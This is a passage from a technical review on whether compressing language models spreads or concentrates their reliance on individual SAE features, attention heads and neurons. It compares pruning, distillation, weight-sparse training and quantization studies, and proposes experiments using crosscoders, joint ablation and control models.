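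If the old dictionary's poor fit to the pruned model were the main problem, an SAE trained on the pruned model should score better. In the 2025 experiments of Gupte and colleagues, it scored worse on both measures than Google's SAE, which wasn't trained on the pruned model's activations. But Google's SAE may have been better overall. We can't separate SAE quality from the effect of pruning without scores for the dense model using an SAE trained by the same procedure as the new one.

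## Do other forms of compression spread reliance or concentrate it?

Most work on other kinds of compression removes attention heads or neurons. These are parts of the language model itself, so researchers can remove them without training an SAE, and differences between SAEs can't distort the result. The clearest results come from distillation, where removing one component usually harms the compressed model more than the original. Borobia and colleagues found the opposite in Gemma when they removed features.

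### Distilled models depend more on single heads

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared three teachers with their students. They looked most closely at GPT-2 (12 layers, 124 million parameters) and its student DistilGPT2 (6 layers, 82 million parameters).

The main task was to continue a series of numbers scattered through a text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." Haskins and Adams scored each model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number in the prompt. The average was 6.11 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT2. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average output on corrupted prompts, and they expressed the effect as a share of the model's own logit difference:

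$$\Delta P = 100 \cdot \frac{\Delta\ell_{\text{ablated}} - \Delta\ell_{\text{base}}}{|\Delta\ell_{\text{base}}|}.$$

Haskins and Adams identified heads that serve the same function in both models and compared the effects of removing them. A value of −50% means the correct number's lead fell by half. The last two columns below show their percentages converted back into logits.

| Job of the head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | GPT-2, logits | DistilGPT2, logits |
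|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the numbers | −33.2% | −87.7% | −2.0 | −3.3 |
| Moving them to the last token | −41.6% | −72.8% | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| Computing the next number | −34.9% | −77.6% | −2.1 | −2.9 |

The student depends more than the teacher on each of these three heads, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 when measured in percentages and 1.1 to 1.6 when measured in logits. The logit ratios are lower because the student started with a smaller lead. The percentages better indicate how much of its ability a model loses, while the logits show how much the head contributed.

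The heads work in sequence, since the model has to detect the numbers before it can move them and compute the next one. If every step is essential and only one head can do it, removing any one head should eliminate the whole logit difference, and the losses from removing each of the three heads separately should add up to about 300%. In DistilGPT2, they add up to 238%, which is fairly close, although removing the entire circuit for the task reduces the logit difference by only 108%. In GPT-2, they add up to 110%, and removing the entire circuit reduces the logit difference by 105%. GPT-2 therefore seems to have other ways of doing part of each step.

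Haskins and Adams attribute the difference to the student's lack of backup heads like those Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2. They argue that the student, with fewer parameters, has less room for alternatives. They found some evidence for this when they restored heads one at a time in a corrupted run. Two heads in one GPT-2 layer recovered information about the numbers, but only one head did in DistilGPT2. They consider one of the two GPT-2 heads a likely backup. But they did not remove the suspected backup together with the main head, so they haven't shown that it takes over when the main head is missing.

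Even if the explanation is right, a model can lose its backup heads without coming to rely on fewer heads. A model with one main head and an inactive backup relies on one head at a time, as does a model with no backup. Ablating the main head hurts the model with no backup more because no other head takes over.

Other changes in the student look more like concentration, as distillation seems to have merged some of GPT-2's functions and dropped others. One of DistilGPT2's MLPs resembles two neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 (cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69 between their main directions of activity), and Haskins and Adams conclude that it performs the functions of both. The student also lacks a GPT-2 head that responds to repeated elements, although removing that head reduced GPT-2's logit difference by 28%.

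### Fewer layers leave fewer components

Haskins and Adams also removed every head and MLP in each model, one at a time, and averaged the losses. The figures below are percentages of each model's own logit difference on the number task, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column compares the student's summed losses with the teacher's.

| Teacher and student | Mean loss, teacher | Mean loss, student | Ratio of means | Ratio of sums |
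|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 0.84 (0.59–1.16) | 2.20 (1.58–2.93) | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | 3.06 (1.71–4.66) | 12.24 (6.45–18.83) | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.26 (3.42–9.57) | 16.89 (10.75–23.55) | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The mean loss is much larger in the student than in its teacher in all three pairs, and their intervals don't overlap. However, every student has half as many layers as its teacher, and therefore half as many components, so its mean would be twice as large even if the losses added up to the same total in both. Halving the students' means and intervals to correct for this makes the intervals overlap in all three pairs. The summed losses are still larger in the students, but the evidence that single components became more important for any reason besides there being fewer of them is much weaker than the uncorrected means suggest.

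Reliance became more concentrated in the simple sense that fewer components now do the task, but this is partly because layers were removed. Setting individual weights to zero leaves the number of heads and MLPs unchanged, so it won't necessarily have the same effect.

The BERT pair is the least informative. On 384 prompts, DistilBERT's average logit difference was −0.17, meaning it slightly preferred the wrong number, so it makes little sense to express its losses as percentages of that difference. (On a smaller set of 100 prompts, the average was 0.49.) Haskins and Adams also point out an exception in this pair. Removing the last MLP reduced BERT's logit difference by 77% but DistilBERT's by only 5%, even though the two MLPs had very similar activations.

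### Minitron, the closest case to pruning

Minitron's developers cut Llama 3.1 8B from 32 layers to 16, choosing the layers to keep by their effect on a commonsense reasoning test, and then trained the pruned model by distillation on 94 billion tokens. Minitron did the number task slightly better than its teacher, with a logit difference of 4.87 against 4.18, so a smaller starting difference can't explain its larger percentage losses.

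In Minitron, eight components each reduced the logit difference by at least 20% when removed, compared with two in Llama. Haskins and Adams report that 2.27% of Minitron's components and 0.95% of Llama's each reduced it by more than 10%. With 32 heads and one MLP per layer, these shares correspond to 12 of 528 components and 10 of 1,056. About the same number of components mattered in both models, but several mattered much more in Minitron, where the last MLP alone accounted for 81% of the logit difference.

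The result also held on 200 short factual questions, a less artificial task. Removing a single component lowered performance by more than 10% for about 10 of Minitron's components (1.89%) and about 7 of Llama's (0.66%).

The Minitron comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pruning, because Haskins and Adams compared the original model with the finished one and did not ablate the 16-layer model before distillation. Either cutting the layers or the later training may have concentrated the computation. Minitron's pruning also removed whole layers, while the March study's pruning removed only individual weights.

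The three teacher-student pairs that Haskins and Adams tested don't show the clear correlation they describe between compression and reliance on single components. The gap within each pair was 9.2 percentage points for GPT-2, which lost 34% of its parameters, and 10.6 for BERT, which lost 39%, but only 1.4 for Llama, which lost 50%. The Llama models are far larger than the others, so size may matter more than the degree of compression.

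The study also didn't test models of the students' size trained without a teacher. A six-layer model trained this way might depend on single heads as much as DistilGPT2 does, in which case the cause would be size rather than distillation. Haskins and Adams acknowledge that they tested only six models, and expect the general trend to carry over to other models better than the details of particular circuits.

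The result may not carry over from heads to features either. Suppose two MLPs in a teacher each write one feature that adds 2 to the right answer's logit, and a single MLP in the student writes both features. Removing that MLP lowers the logit by 4, compared with 2 for either of the teacher's MLPs, but removing either feature lowers it by 2 in both models. The student concentrates the same features in fewer components without changing how information is distributed across features. A model could even rely more on single heads while relying less on single features, so the distillation results don't directly contradict the results in Gemma.

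### Spare heads in earlier transformers

The idea that trained transformers have more attention heads than they need predates this work by several years. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) studied a translation model with 16 heads per attention layer and a version of BERT with 12. It tested removing all but one head from a single layer at a time, without retraining the model or changing the other layers. In most layers, one head was enough to maintain performance.

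One exception was the last layer that connects the translation to the source text, where keeping only one head lowered the translation score by at least 13.5 BLEU points (BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with human translations). The researchers chose which head to keep using one set of texts and tested the result on another. On the second set, keeping a single head made no statistically significant difference in half of the translation model's layers.

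If removing 15 heads together does little harm, the remaining head and the rest of the model can work without them, but the 15 heads weren't necessarily copies of the one that remained. The result also doesn't show that every layer could be reduced to one head at the same time, because the intact layers may have helped the reduced one.

This experiment suggests how compression could increase reliance on single heads. If compression removes the spare heads first, the model may perform as well as before, but the next head removed will be one it needs. This can happen without information moving between heads. It would explain the larger ablation effects after compression, but not the smaller ones in Gemma.

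### Training with few weights from the start

One-shot pruning removes weights from a model that learned to use all of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small models on Python code, keeping few weights non-zero for much of the training. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They lowered the number of weights they kept over roughly the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about one non-zero weight in a thousand.

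They then measured how much of each model was needed for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they held everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The parts of a circuit are individual neurons, single channels of attention heads, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. Its size is the number of non-zero weights connecting these parts.

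Circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted Python code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 parts and 9 connections. Removing only the circuits severely harmed performance, so the rest of the network could not replace them. Among models with the same total number of weights, those with fewer non-zero weights had smaller circuits but made worse predictions.

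Gao, Rajaram and colleagues' explanation is that when a neuron can connect to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, training discourages the model from spreading a concept across many coordinates or using more neurons than it needs. Borobia and colleagues suggest that removing weights instead pushes a model to spread information more broadly.

The two ideas may not conflict, because they concern very different models. A weight-sparse model is trained under the sparsity constraint and can learn a compact solution, while a one-shot pruned model keeps what remains of a solution that relied on the removed weights. The sparsest of the weight-sparse models also have 99.9% of their weights set to zero, compared with 30% in the March study's ablations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also set three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network, which may have contributed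 to the smaller circuits.

The factor of 16 probably overstates how much more concentrated the computation is, because it counts connections instead of parts. Suppose four neurons read from four coordinates. In a dense model, every neuron connects to every coordinate, so there are 16 connections. In a weight-sparse model where each neuron reads from only one coordinate, there are four. The weight-sparse circuit is four times smaller by this measure, although both circuits have eight parts.

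The concentration is also incomplete. On harder tasks, many concepts were still spread across several parts that had other functions too, though less so than in dense models. In a circuit that counts open brackets, the researchers found parts that seemed redundant and merged them by hand.

Dense models may also be less spread out than they look. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement, and that a computation can be described about as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features. This is compatible with the usual objection that a single neuron does several unrelated things, because a task can depend on only a few neurons even if each of them also serves other tasks. A count of 100 neurons isn't comparable with a count of connections,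 but it shows how much the apparent spread of a dense model depends on the units and the search method.

### Quantization gives no consistent pattern

Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, is closer to one-shot pruning in that the common methods don't retrain the model. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared models at their normal 16-bit precision with 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Accuracy usually fell by no more than a few percentage points.

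They suspected that quantization might create redundancy, since rounding can turn slightly different values into the same value. To test this, they counted pairs of neurons whose activations had an absolute correlation above 0.8. They also used gradients to estimate each neuron's contribution to the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. They called a neuron salient if its contribution was more than 80% of the largest in its layer.

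| Model | Measure | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Correlated pairs | 907,352 | 748,867 | 781,583 |
| Llama 2 7B | Correlated pairs | 21,644 | 24,124 | 23,315 |
| Phi-2 | Salient neurons | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Llama 2 7B | Salient neurons | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Salient neurons | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Salient neurons | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
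| Mistral 7B | Salient neurons | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

The number of correlated pairs fell by 14–17% in Phi-2 and rose by 8–11% in Llama 2. The number of salient neurons rose in Phi-2 and the smaller Qwen model but fell in the larger Qwen model and Mistral. In Llama 2, it rose only at 4 bits. The two measures can also move in opposite directions within a single model, as they did in Phi-2.

Singh and Sajjad suggest that small quantized models use more neurons to compensate for the noise that rounding adds, while large models at full precision have richer, more distributed representations that quantization partly suppresses. Borobia and colleagues likewise explained each direction of change separately for Gemma and Llama. The noise explanation also fits some of the results poorly, since Phi-2 and the smaller Qwen model had more salient neurons at 8 bits than at 4, even though rounding to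 4 bits adds much more noise.

The number of salient neurons can also rise when no neuron contributes more, because the threshold for salience depends on the largest contribution. Suppose three neurons contribute 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7, and only the first is salient. If quantization reduces that neuron's contribution to 0.8, all three pass the threshold. Singh and Sajjad also pooled the salient neurons from all the questions and counted each neuron once, so a higher count need not mean that the model used more neurons for any one question.

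Singh and Sajjad did not remove any neurons, so they did not measure reliance or redundancy in the sense that matters for ablation. Two neurons can be active on the same texts even if later layers use only one of them. Other work on quantized models offers little help so far, and *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes mechanistic studies of these models as preliminary and fragmented.

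Duan's results are more direct evidence of whether quantization and pruning affect a model differently. In Gemma 2 2B, 6-bit quantization left 51% of active features with a correlation above 0.9, compared with 39% after magnitude pruning at a similar perplexity. Of the features that fell below 0.9 under either method, 79% did so under both. That is almost the highest share possible for sets of these sizes, so pruning also degraded nearly every feature that quantization degraded. The rank correlation between the amounts of damage the two methods did to each feature was 0.98.

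Duan's explanation is that any disturbance of this size blurs features with weak signals, whether it comes from rounding weights or deleting them. If so, we have little reason to expect one-shot pruning to reorganise information in a way that quantization does not. But even if the activations match, their effects on the output may differ.

Duan's results may also help explain the March study's unusually high perplexity of 410 for dense Gemma 2 2B. He measured 459 on blocks of 256 tokens, the context length in the March study, but only 46 with a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. The short context may therefore have raised Gemma's perplexity more than Llama's normal perplexity suggests. However, Duan used different software for the two measurements, so context length may not explain the whole difference.

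### Retraining, units or the kind of compression?

The studies differ in so many ways at once that one cannot simply compare their results.

| Compression | What the researchers removed | Retrained? | How they scaled the effect | Result after compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot pruning (Borobia and colleagues) | One SAE feature | No | KL divergence in nats | Smaller effect in two Gemma models, slightly larger in Llama |
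| One-shot pruning (Gupte and colleagues) | Ten SAE features | No | Change in classifier accuracy | Smaller effect in Gemma, mixed in Mistral |
| Distillation (Haskins and Adams) | One head or MLP | Yes | Share of the model's own logit difference | Larger effect on average in all three pairs |
| Weight-sparse training (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues) | Everything outside a circuit | Trained with few weights | Connections needed for a fixed task loss | Smaller circuits |
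| Quantization (Singh and Sajjad) | Nothing | No | Counts of neurons and pairs | Varies by model |

Retraining is the explanation that best fits the overall pattern. Distillation and weight-sparse training both let a model adapt to having fewer parts or connections, and both made the model rely more on a small number of them. Training could plausibly do this by merging two functions into one component and adjusting the later layers to use the result. Compression without retraining had mixed effects, as one might expect if it damages each model differently and leaves it no chance to reorganise.

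The unit of ablation could also explain this contrast. The two studies of retrained models looked at heads, MLPs and neurons, while the two pruning studies removed SAE features. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of single-head ablations before and after one-shot pruning, or of single-feature ablations in a teacher and its distilled student. As the merged MLPs show, reliance on components can change without any change in reliance on features. But the choice of unit can't explain why the effect of removing a feature fell in Gemma and rose in Llama, or why the number of salient neurons rose in some quantized models and fell in others.

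The scale of measurement matters less for the direction of the results. Converting the distillation percentages into logits shrinks the differences between the matched heads in GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 but doesn't reverse them. Minitron had a larger logit difference than its teacher. The March study's average KL divergences don't allow a similar check.

Removing whole layers has a clearly different effect from other kinds of compression, since fewer components then have to do the same work. The choice of method seems to matter less when it only disturbs the weights, because pruning and quantization cause very similar damage in Duan's results. If one-shot pruning did spread information across features in Gemma, it did so without training, whereas the training that changed how the distilled and weight-sparse models work concentrated their reliance.

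## What experiment would separate the explanations?

A few changes to the March study's design would separate these explanations, and none needs a large model. The experimenter would remove features more cleanly, analyze both models with more than one dictionary, ablate features jointly, and add comparison models that predict badly for reasons other than pruning. Borobia and colleagues offer their trained SAEs on request, which would save much of the work. Gemma 2 2B, which pruning damaged little, is probably the best model to start with, once the experimenter measures a normal perplexity for the dense version.

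### Removing one feature and nothing else

The experimenter should subtract only the feature's contribution, as in form (b) of ablation, and compare the prediction with that of the untouched model. The SAE's reconstruction error then can't cause the divergence. The March study's SAEs subtract a mean from each activation and divide by a standard deviation $\sigma$ before encoding it, so the experimenter has to multiply $f_i d_i$ by $\sigma$ before subtracting it. Otherwise the length of the removed vector would be off by a factor of $\sigma$, which may differ between models.

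The average should include only tokens on which the feature is active. This rules out two explanations, silent features and features that one dictionary has split by case. Each half of a split feature keeps its full effect where it is active. Cho and colleagues searched 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens and dropped any feature that was active on fewer than five tokens. In that much text, a feature with the average firing rate of the March study's Gemma 3 dictionary would be active on about 3,600 tokens.

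Removing a feature can also have a small effect because the feature makes up a small part of the activation. The experiment should therefore compare features whose removed vectors have similar lengths relative to the residual stream. Cho and colleagues used control features whose average activation was within a factor of two of the ablated feature's. Comparing a feature with these controls shows whether it matters more than its peers, but not whether pruning has made the later layers less sensitive overall.

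To test whether the pruned model is less sensitive in general, one can subtract a random vector of the same length as the removed feature, at the same token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing a feature changes the right token's logit by 0.5 in the dense model and 0.2 in the pruned one, while subtracting a random vector changes it by 0.05 and 0.02. Both effects are 60% smaller in the pruned model, so it responds less to any disturbance, and the drop is not specific to features. The random vectors should vary in the same way as real activations, or many will point in directions the model barely uses.

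Because KL divergence depends on the model's confidence, a study should report logit changes beside it. This is easiest on tasks with two candidate answers, such as a singular and a plural verb. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, score such tasks by the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. The term that makes the probabilities sum to one cancels in the subtraction, which leaves a difference between two logits:

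$$\ln p(\text{right}) - \ln p(\text{wrong}) = \ell_{\text{right}} - \ell_{\text{wrong}}.$$

The rest of the vocabulary can't affect this score. On ordinary text, the right token's logit minus the median logit is a reasonable substitute.

Measuring how many logits each removal changes would also help. Gao and colleagues applied the participation ratio formula to the logit changes at the ablated token and later ones. In GPT-2, removing an SAE feature affected the equivalent of 10–14% of these logits, while removing one coordinate of the residual stream affected 60%. Random changes would give about 64%. If the figure for features rose towards 60% after pruning, the effect of removing a feature would have become less specific and more like a general disturbance.

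### Two models, three dictionaries

To find out whether the model or the dictionary changed, the experimenter should analyze both models with a dictionary trained on the dense model, then again with one trained on the pruned model. The table uses invented numbers to show what average single-feature effects might look like in three simple cases.

| What happened | Dense model, dense dictionary | Pruned model, dense dictionary | Dense model, pruned dictionary | Pruned model, pruned dictionary |
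|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning changed the model | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Each dictionary fits only its own model | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The pruned model's dictionary divides information more finely | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Borobia and colleagues compared only the combinations in the first and last columns, where a changed model and a finer dictionary give the same result.

A third dictionary can come from a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Both models process the same text. The crosscoder combines their activations $a^D$ (dense) and $a^P$ (pruned) into one set of feature activations, and then reconstructs each model's activation with separate directions:

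$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^D a^D + W^P a^P + c),$$

$$\hat a^D = b^D + \sum_i f_i d_i^D, \qquad \hat a^P = b^P + \sum_i f_i d_i^P.$$

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has one activation, $f_i$, and two directions, $d_i^D$ in the dense model and $d_i^P$ in the pruned model, so by construction it has a counterpart in the other model that is active on the same tokens. To ablate the feature, the experimenter subtracts $f_i d_i^D$ from the dense model's activation vector and $f_i d_i^P$ from the pruned model's. To measure whether the models share a feature, *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) divides the length of one direction by the sum of both lengths. A value near 0.5 means that the models share the feature, and a value near 1 means that only one of them has it.

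Bayazit and colleagues have done something close to the required comparison, using versions of one model saved at different points in its training. They trained their crosscoders, which had 16,384 features, on 400 million tokens, compared with 1.5 million for the March study's SAEs. They used gradients to estimate, rather than measure, how much zeroing each feature would harm subject-verb agreement in each version. They then divided each estimate by the feature's total across the versions to get each version's share. In Pythia 1B, a feature for *man* mattered early in training, hardly at all in between, and again at the end, with shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 after one billion, four billion and 286 billion tokens.

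A feature with an effect of 3 in the dense model and 1 in the pruned model has a share of 0.25 in the pruned model. If nearly all features had a share of about 0.25, the whole path from this layer to the output would have weakened. If information had spread and the total effect had stayed the same, some features would have gained what others lost, so many shares would be above 0.5.

Crosscoders have biases of their own. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that joint training favours shared features, because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models. This could hide features that exist only after pruning. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which a feature seems to belong to only one model even though the other contains the same information and the crosscoder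 reconstructs it there from different features. In a comparison with a pruned model, this error could easily look like spreading.

That paper prefers a crosscoder called BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active and so discourages redundant ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) adds a reserved set of shared features, whose activity is penalized only 10–20% as much as that of the others. But a dictionary that discourages redundant features may also hide redundancy in the model, so the crosscoder should supplement the two ordinary dictionaries.

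### Counting how many features must go

Joint ablation most directly tests whether information has spread across features. For each prompt, the experimenter removes every feature active at the chosen token and records the total loss $T$ in logits. The experimenter then ranks the features by their individual effects, removes them cumulatively from the largest down, and counts how many must be removed before the loss reaches $T/2$. This half-effect count should rise if the model has come to depend on more features.

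This example uses invented numbers. In the dense model, 12 features support the right answer. In one pruned version, 30 features provide the same total support. In another, the original 12 features have lost 60% of their effect. The features' effects are additive in all three models.

| | Dense | Pruned, spread | Pruned, weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 12 | 30 | 12 |
| Effects in logits | 2.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, two of 0.2, four of 0.1 | six of 0.4, twelve of 0.2, twelve of 0.1 | 40% of the dense effects |
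| Total effect $T$ | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Average single effect | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Largest effect as a share of $T$ | 33% | 7% | 33% |
| Half-effect count | 2 | 9 | 2 |

In the dense model, the two largest features account for 3.2 of the 6.0 logits. In the spread model, the six largest account for only 2.4, so reaching 3.0 requires ablating three more. A study of single ablations would find the same fall, from 0.5 to 0.2, in both pruned models. Dividing by $T$ distinguishes the two models without counting features, because the weakened features keep the same shares as before.

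Marks and colleagues showed that removing features jointly works well with the reconstruction error left in place. Removing only a few highly ranked features eliminated the ability of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B to choose the right verb. The same effect required removing hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. The number of features that must be removed from a dense model may therefore start low on such a task, which leaves plenty of room for it to rise after pruning.

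Full copies need a different test, because removing any one of them has no effect, which makes the ranking arbitrary. The experimenter can remove all the active features, then restore them one at a time. Restoring a full copy recovers all of the lost performance, while restoring a feature that carries a third of the signal recovers a third of it.

Single removal, cumulative removal and restoration together take fewer than 200 runs per prompt when 64 features are active, which is practical for a model with one or two billion parameters. Gradient estimates would take less compute but are a poor guide here. Sarkar and Deka found that theirs had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the effects of replacing features by their averages, too low to distinguish from zero in their sample.

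The total $T$ covers only what the dictionary captures. If pruning moved information from the features into the reconstruction error, $T$ would fall even if the model used that information as before. A study should therefore also report the effect of removing the error term, both alone and together with the features.

### Holding later components at their original outputs

To detect self-repair, the experimenter first runs the model intact and saves the output of every attention layer and MLP after the feature. During the ablated run, the experimenter replaces one component's output with its saved value and lets the others respond to the ablation. If this increases the loss, that component was repairing part of the damage. If it decreases the loss, the component normally carries part of the feature's effect on the prediction.

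Holding all later components fixed would block both the repair and the feature's normal influence through those components. This would leave only its direct effect on the logits, which is usually small in the middle of a model. In Gemma 2 2B, Cho and colleagues found that removing a feature in the last quarter of the layers lowered its token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing one in the first quarter. Removing an early feature disturbed the following layers about 7 to 16 times as much as removing a late one. The experiment should therefore include a late layer, where holding later components fixed still leaves a sizeable effect to measure.

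For features in middle layers, the experimenter can find the components that compensate for the ablation and hold them all at their original values at once. Some components will seem to compensate by chance, so the experimenter should choose them on half of the prompts and measure the repair on the other half. The normalisation factor should also keep its original value, as Rushing and Nanda recommend. Both the pruned and the dense model need this test, because repair could explain a smaller ablation effect in the pruned model only if the repair is larger there.

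### Zero, an average or another prompt's value

Replacing a component's output can harm a prediction in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing gives later layers false information, because the replacement value resembles a different input or conflicts with the rest of the activation. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model relied on the component.

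To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component with the constant $a^*$ that minimizes $g(a)$, the average loss when the component is replaced with $a$. No replacement that ignores the input can do better, because drawing the replacement $A$ at random gives an average loss of $\mathbb{E}[g(A)]$, which is at least $g(a^*)$.

They tested this on GPT-2's heads and MLPs with the two-name task that Wang and colleagues used. For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation (which uses the component's average) and 18% of that under resampling (which uses its value on another random prompt). Most of the damage from these common methods was therefore spoofing. They also compared each method with substituting the component's output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with this substitution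 was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and for resampling, and 0.91 for the best constant. The choice of replacement value changes both how important components seem and which ones seem most important.

The choice of ablation method can also change how many components a circuit seems to need. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation was so harsh that a working submodel had to keep more components than under mean ablation.

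The problem is probably smaller for SAE features than for heads. If a feature is active on 0.69% of tokens with a typical value of 10, its average over all tokens is 0.07, and its value on a random other token is nearly always zero, so the three common methods give almost the same result. They differ more for frequent features. They also differ a great deal if the average is taken only over tokens where the feature is active, because that leaves the feature on at its typical strength.

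Setting the feature's activation to zero is a sensible main choice, with the best constant as a check. The activation is a single number, so finding the best constant only requires trying a range of values separately in each model. If pruning reduced the effect of zero ablation but not the effect of ablation with the best constant, the pruned model would merely have become less sensitive to unusual activations.

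### Models that are equally bad for other reasons

Pruning to several levels shows whether the half-effect count rises steadily with weight sparsity, but perplexity rises too, so the experiment needs models in which sparsity and perplexity vary separately. Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights of Gemma 2 2B in four ways, which kept sparsity fixed while perplexity varied. Wanda gave a perplexity of 212 when every layer lost the same share of weights, and 148 when early layers lost fewer and later ones more. SparseGPT gave 141 and 98 under the same two schemes. If the ablation effect follows perplexity across these four models, damage is the better explanation. The March study's Gemma 3 models allow a comparison of different sparsities at fairly similar perplexities, since magnitude pruning at 30% gave 333 and Wanda at 20% gave 286.

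A dense model with noise added to its weights would be a stricter control. The experimenter would increase the noise until the model's perplexity matched that of the pruned one, then train a dictionary on the noisy model and repeat the ablations. If single-feature effects fall just as much in the noisy model, the drop isn't specific to setting weights to zero. The average entropy of the predictions should match too, because models with equal perplexity can differ in confidence.

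Another test is to retrain the pruned model briefly, keeping the removed weights at zero, until its predictions recover. If damage caused the smaller effects, they should return towards the dense model's level. If they stay small and the half-effect count stays high, spreading becomes more likely. Retraining can itself rearrange information, so the experimenter should measure at several points during retraining and give the dense model the same extra training as a control.

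### Sampling prompts, features and dictionaries

Using more prompts doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of SAE seed. Suppose, for illustration, that the average effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 logits across SAE seeds. With five seeds, this variation alone gives a standard error of $0.1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.045$ logits.

A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can account for variation across seeds, features and prompts. Each round draws seeds with replacement, then features from each drawn seed's dictionary, then one set of prompts for both models, and recalculates the difference between the dense and pruned models. The middle 95% of the differences from a few thousand rounds forms the interval. With a crosscoder, both models should also use the same drawn features.

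Leaving out a source of variation makes the interval too narrow. Sarkar and Deka found that the number of influential features grew by a factor of 4.35 when the dictionary grew by a factor of 64, with an interval from 3.86 to 4.91. They resampled only the features, so the interval ignores variation between prompts and SAEs. Using few seeds also makes the interval too narrow. With $n$ seeds, the bootstrap shrinks the standard error of an average by a factor of about $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, which makes it 18% too small for three seeds, 11% for five and 5% for ten. Ten seeds would be a reasonable target.

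The weights Wanda removes also depend on its calibration text, so a study should prune several models with different calibration samples for at least one pruning level. Three language models are too few to resample, so the study should report results for each one separately.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the pruned model with the dense one and assumes that one explanation acts alone.

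| Explanation | Single effects | Effect of removing all features | Half-effect count | Most telling control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading | Smaller | About the same | Higher | Some crosscoder features gain influence while others lose it |
| Redundancy | Smaller, often near zero | About the same | Higher | Restoring one feature recovers most of the loss |
| Self-repair | Smaller | Smaller | About the same | Holding later components restores the dense model's effect |
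| Weakened paths | Smaller | Smaller by the same proportion | About the same | Nearly all crosscoder features lose influence alike |
| Model damage | Smaller or larger | Follows perplexity | Uncertain | An equally bad noisy model shows the same change |
| Changed dictionary | Smaller | About the same | Higher | The change follows the dictionary, whichever model it reads |

Real results could mix these patterns. For instance, a lower total with a higher count would suggest both weakening and spreading. The damage and weakened-path explanations also overlap, because damaging a model can weaken its paths. The spreading hypothesis can still be tested, because it predicts a higher half-effect count after pruning. If the count doesn't rise with any of the three dictionaries, pruning has not made the model depend on more features in the layer tested.

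A study that reports only that ablating single features has smaller effects in the pruned model can't distinguish between these explanations. If it kept the reconstruction error in place and measured at tokens where the feature was active, a reader may infer that the prediction now depends less on each tested feature when the others are left intact. This is useful to anyone who wants to change a pruned model's behaviour by editing one feature. Larger single-feature effects are slightly more informative, because spreading, redundancy and self-repair would all make them smaller, but damage or a coarser dictionary could still have caused the increase.
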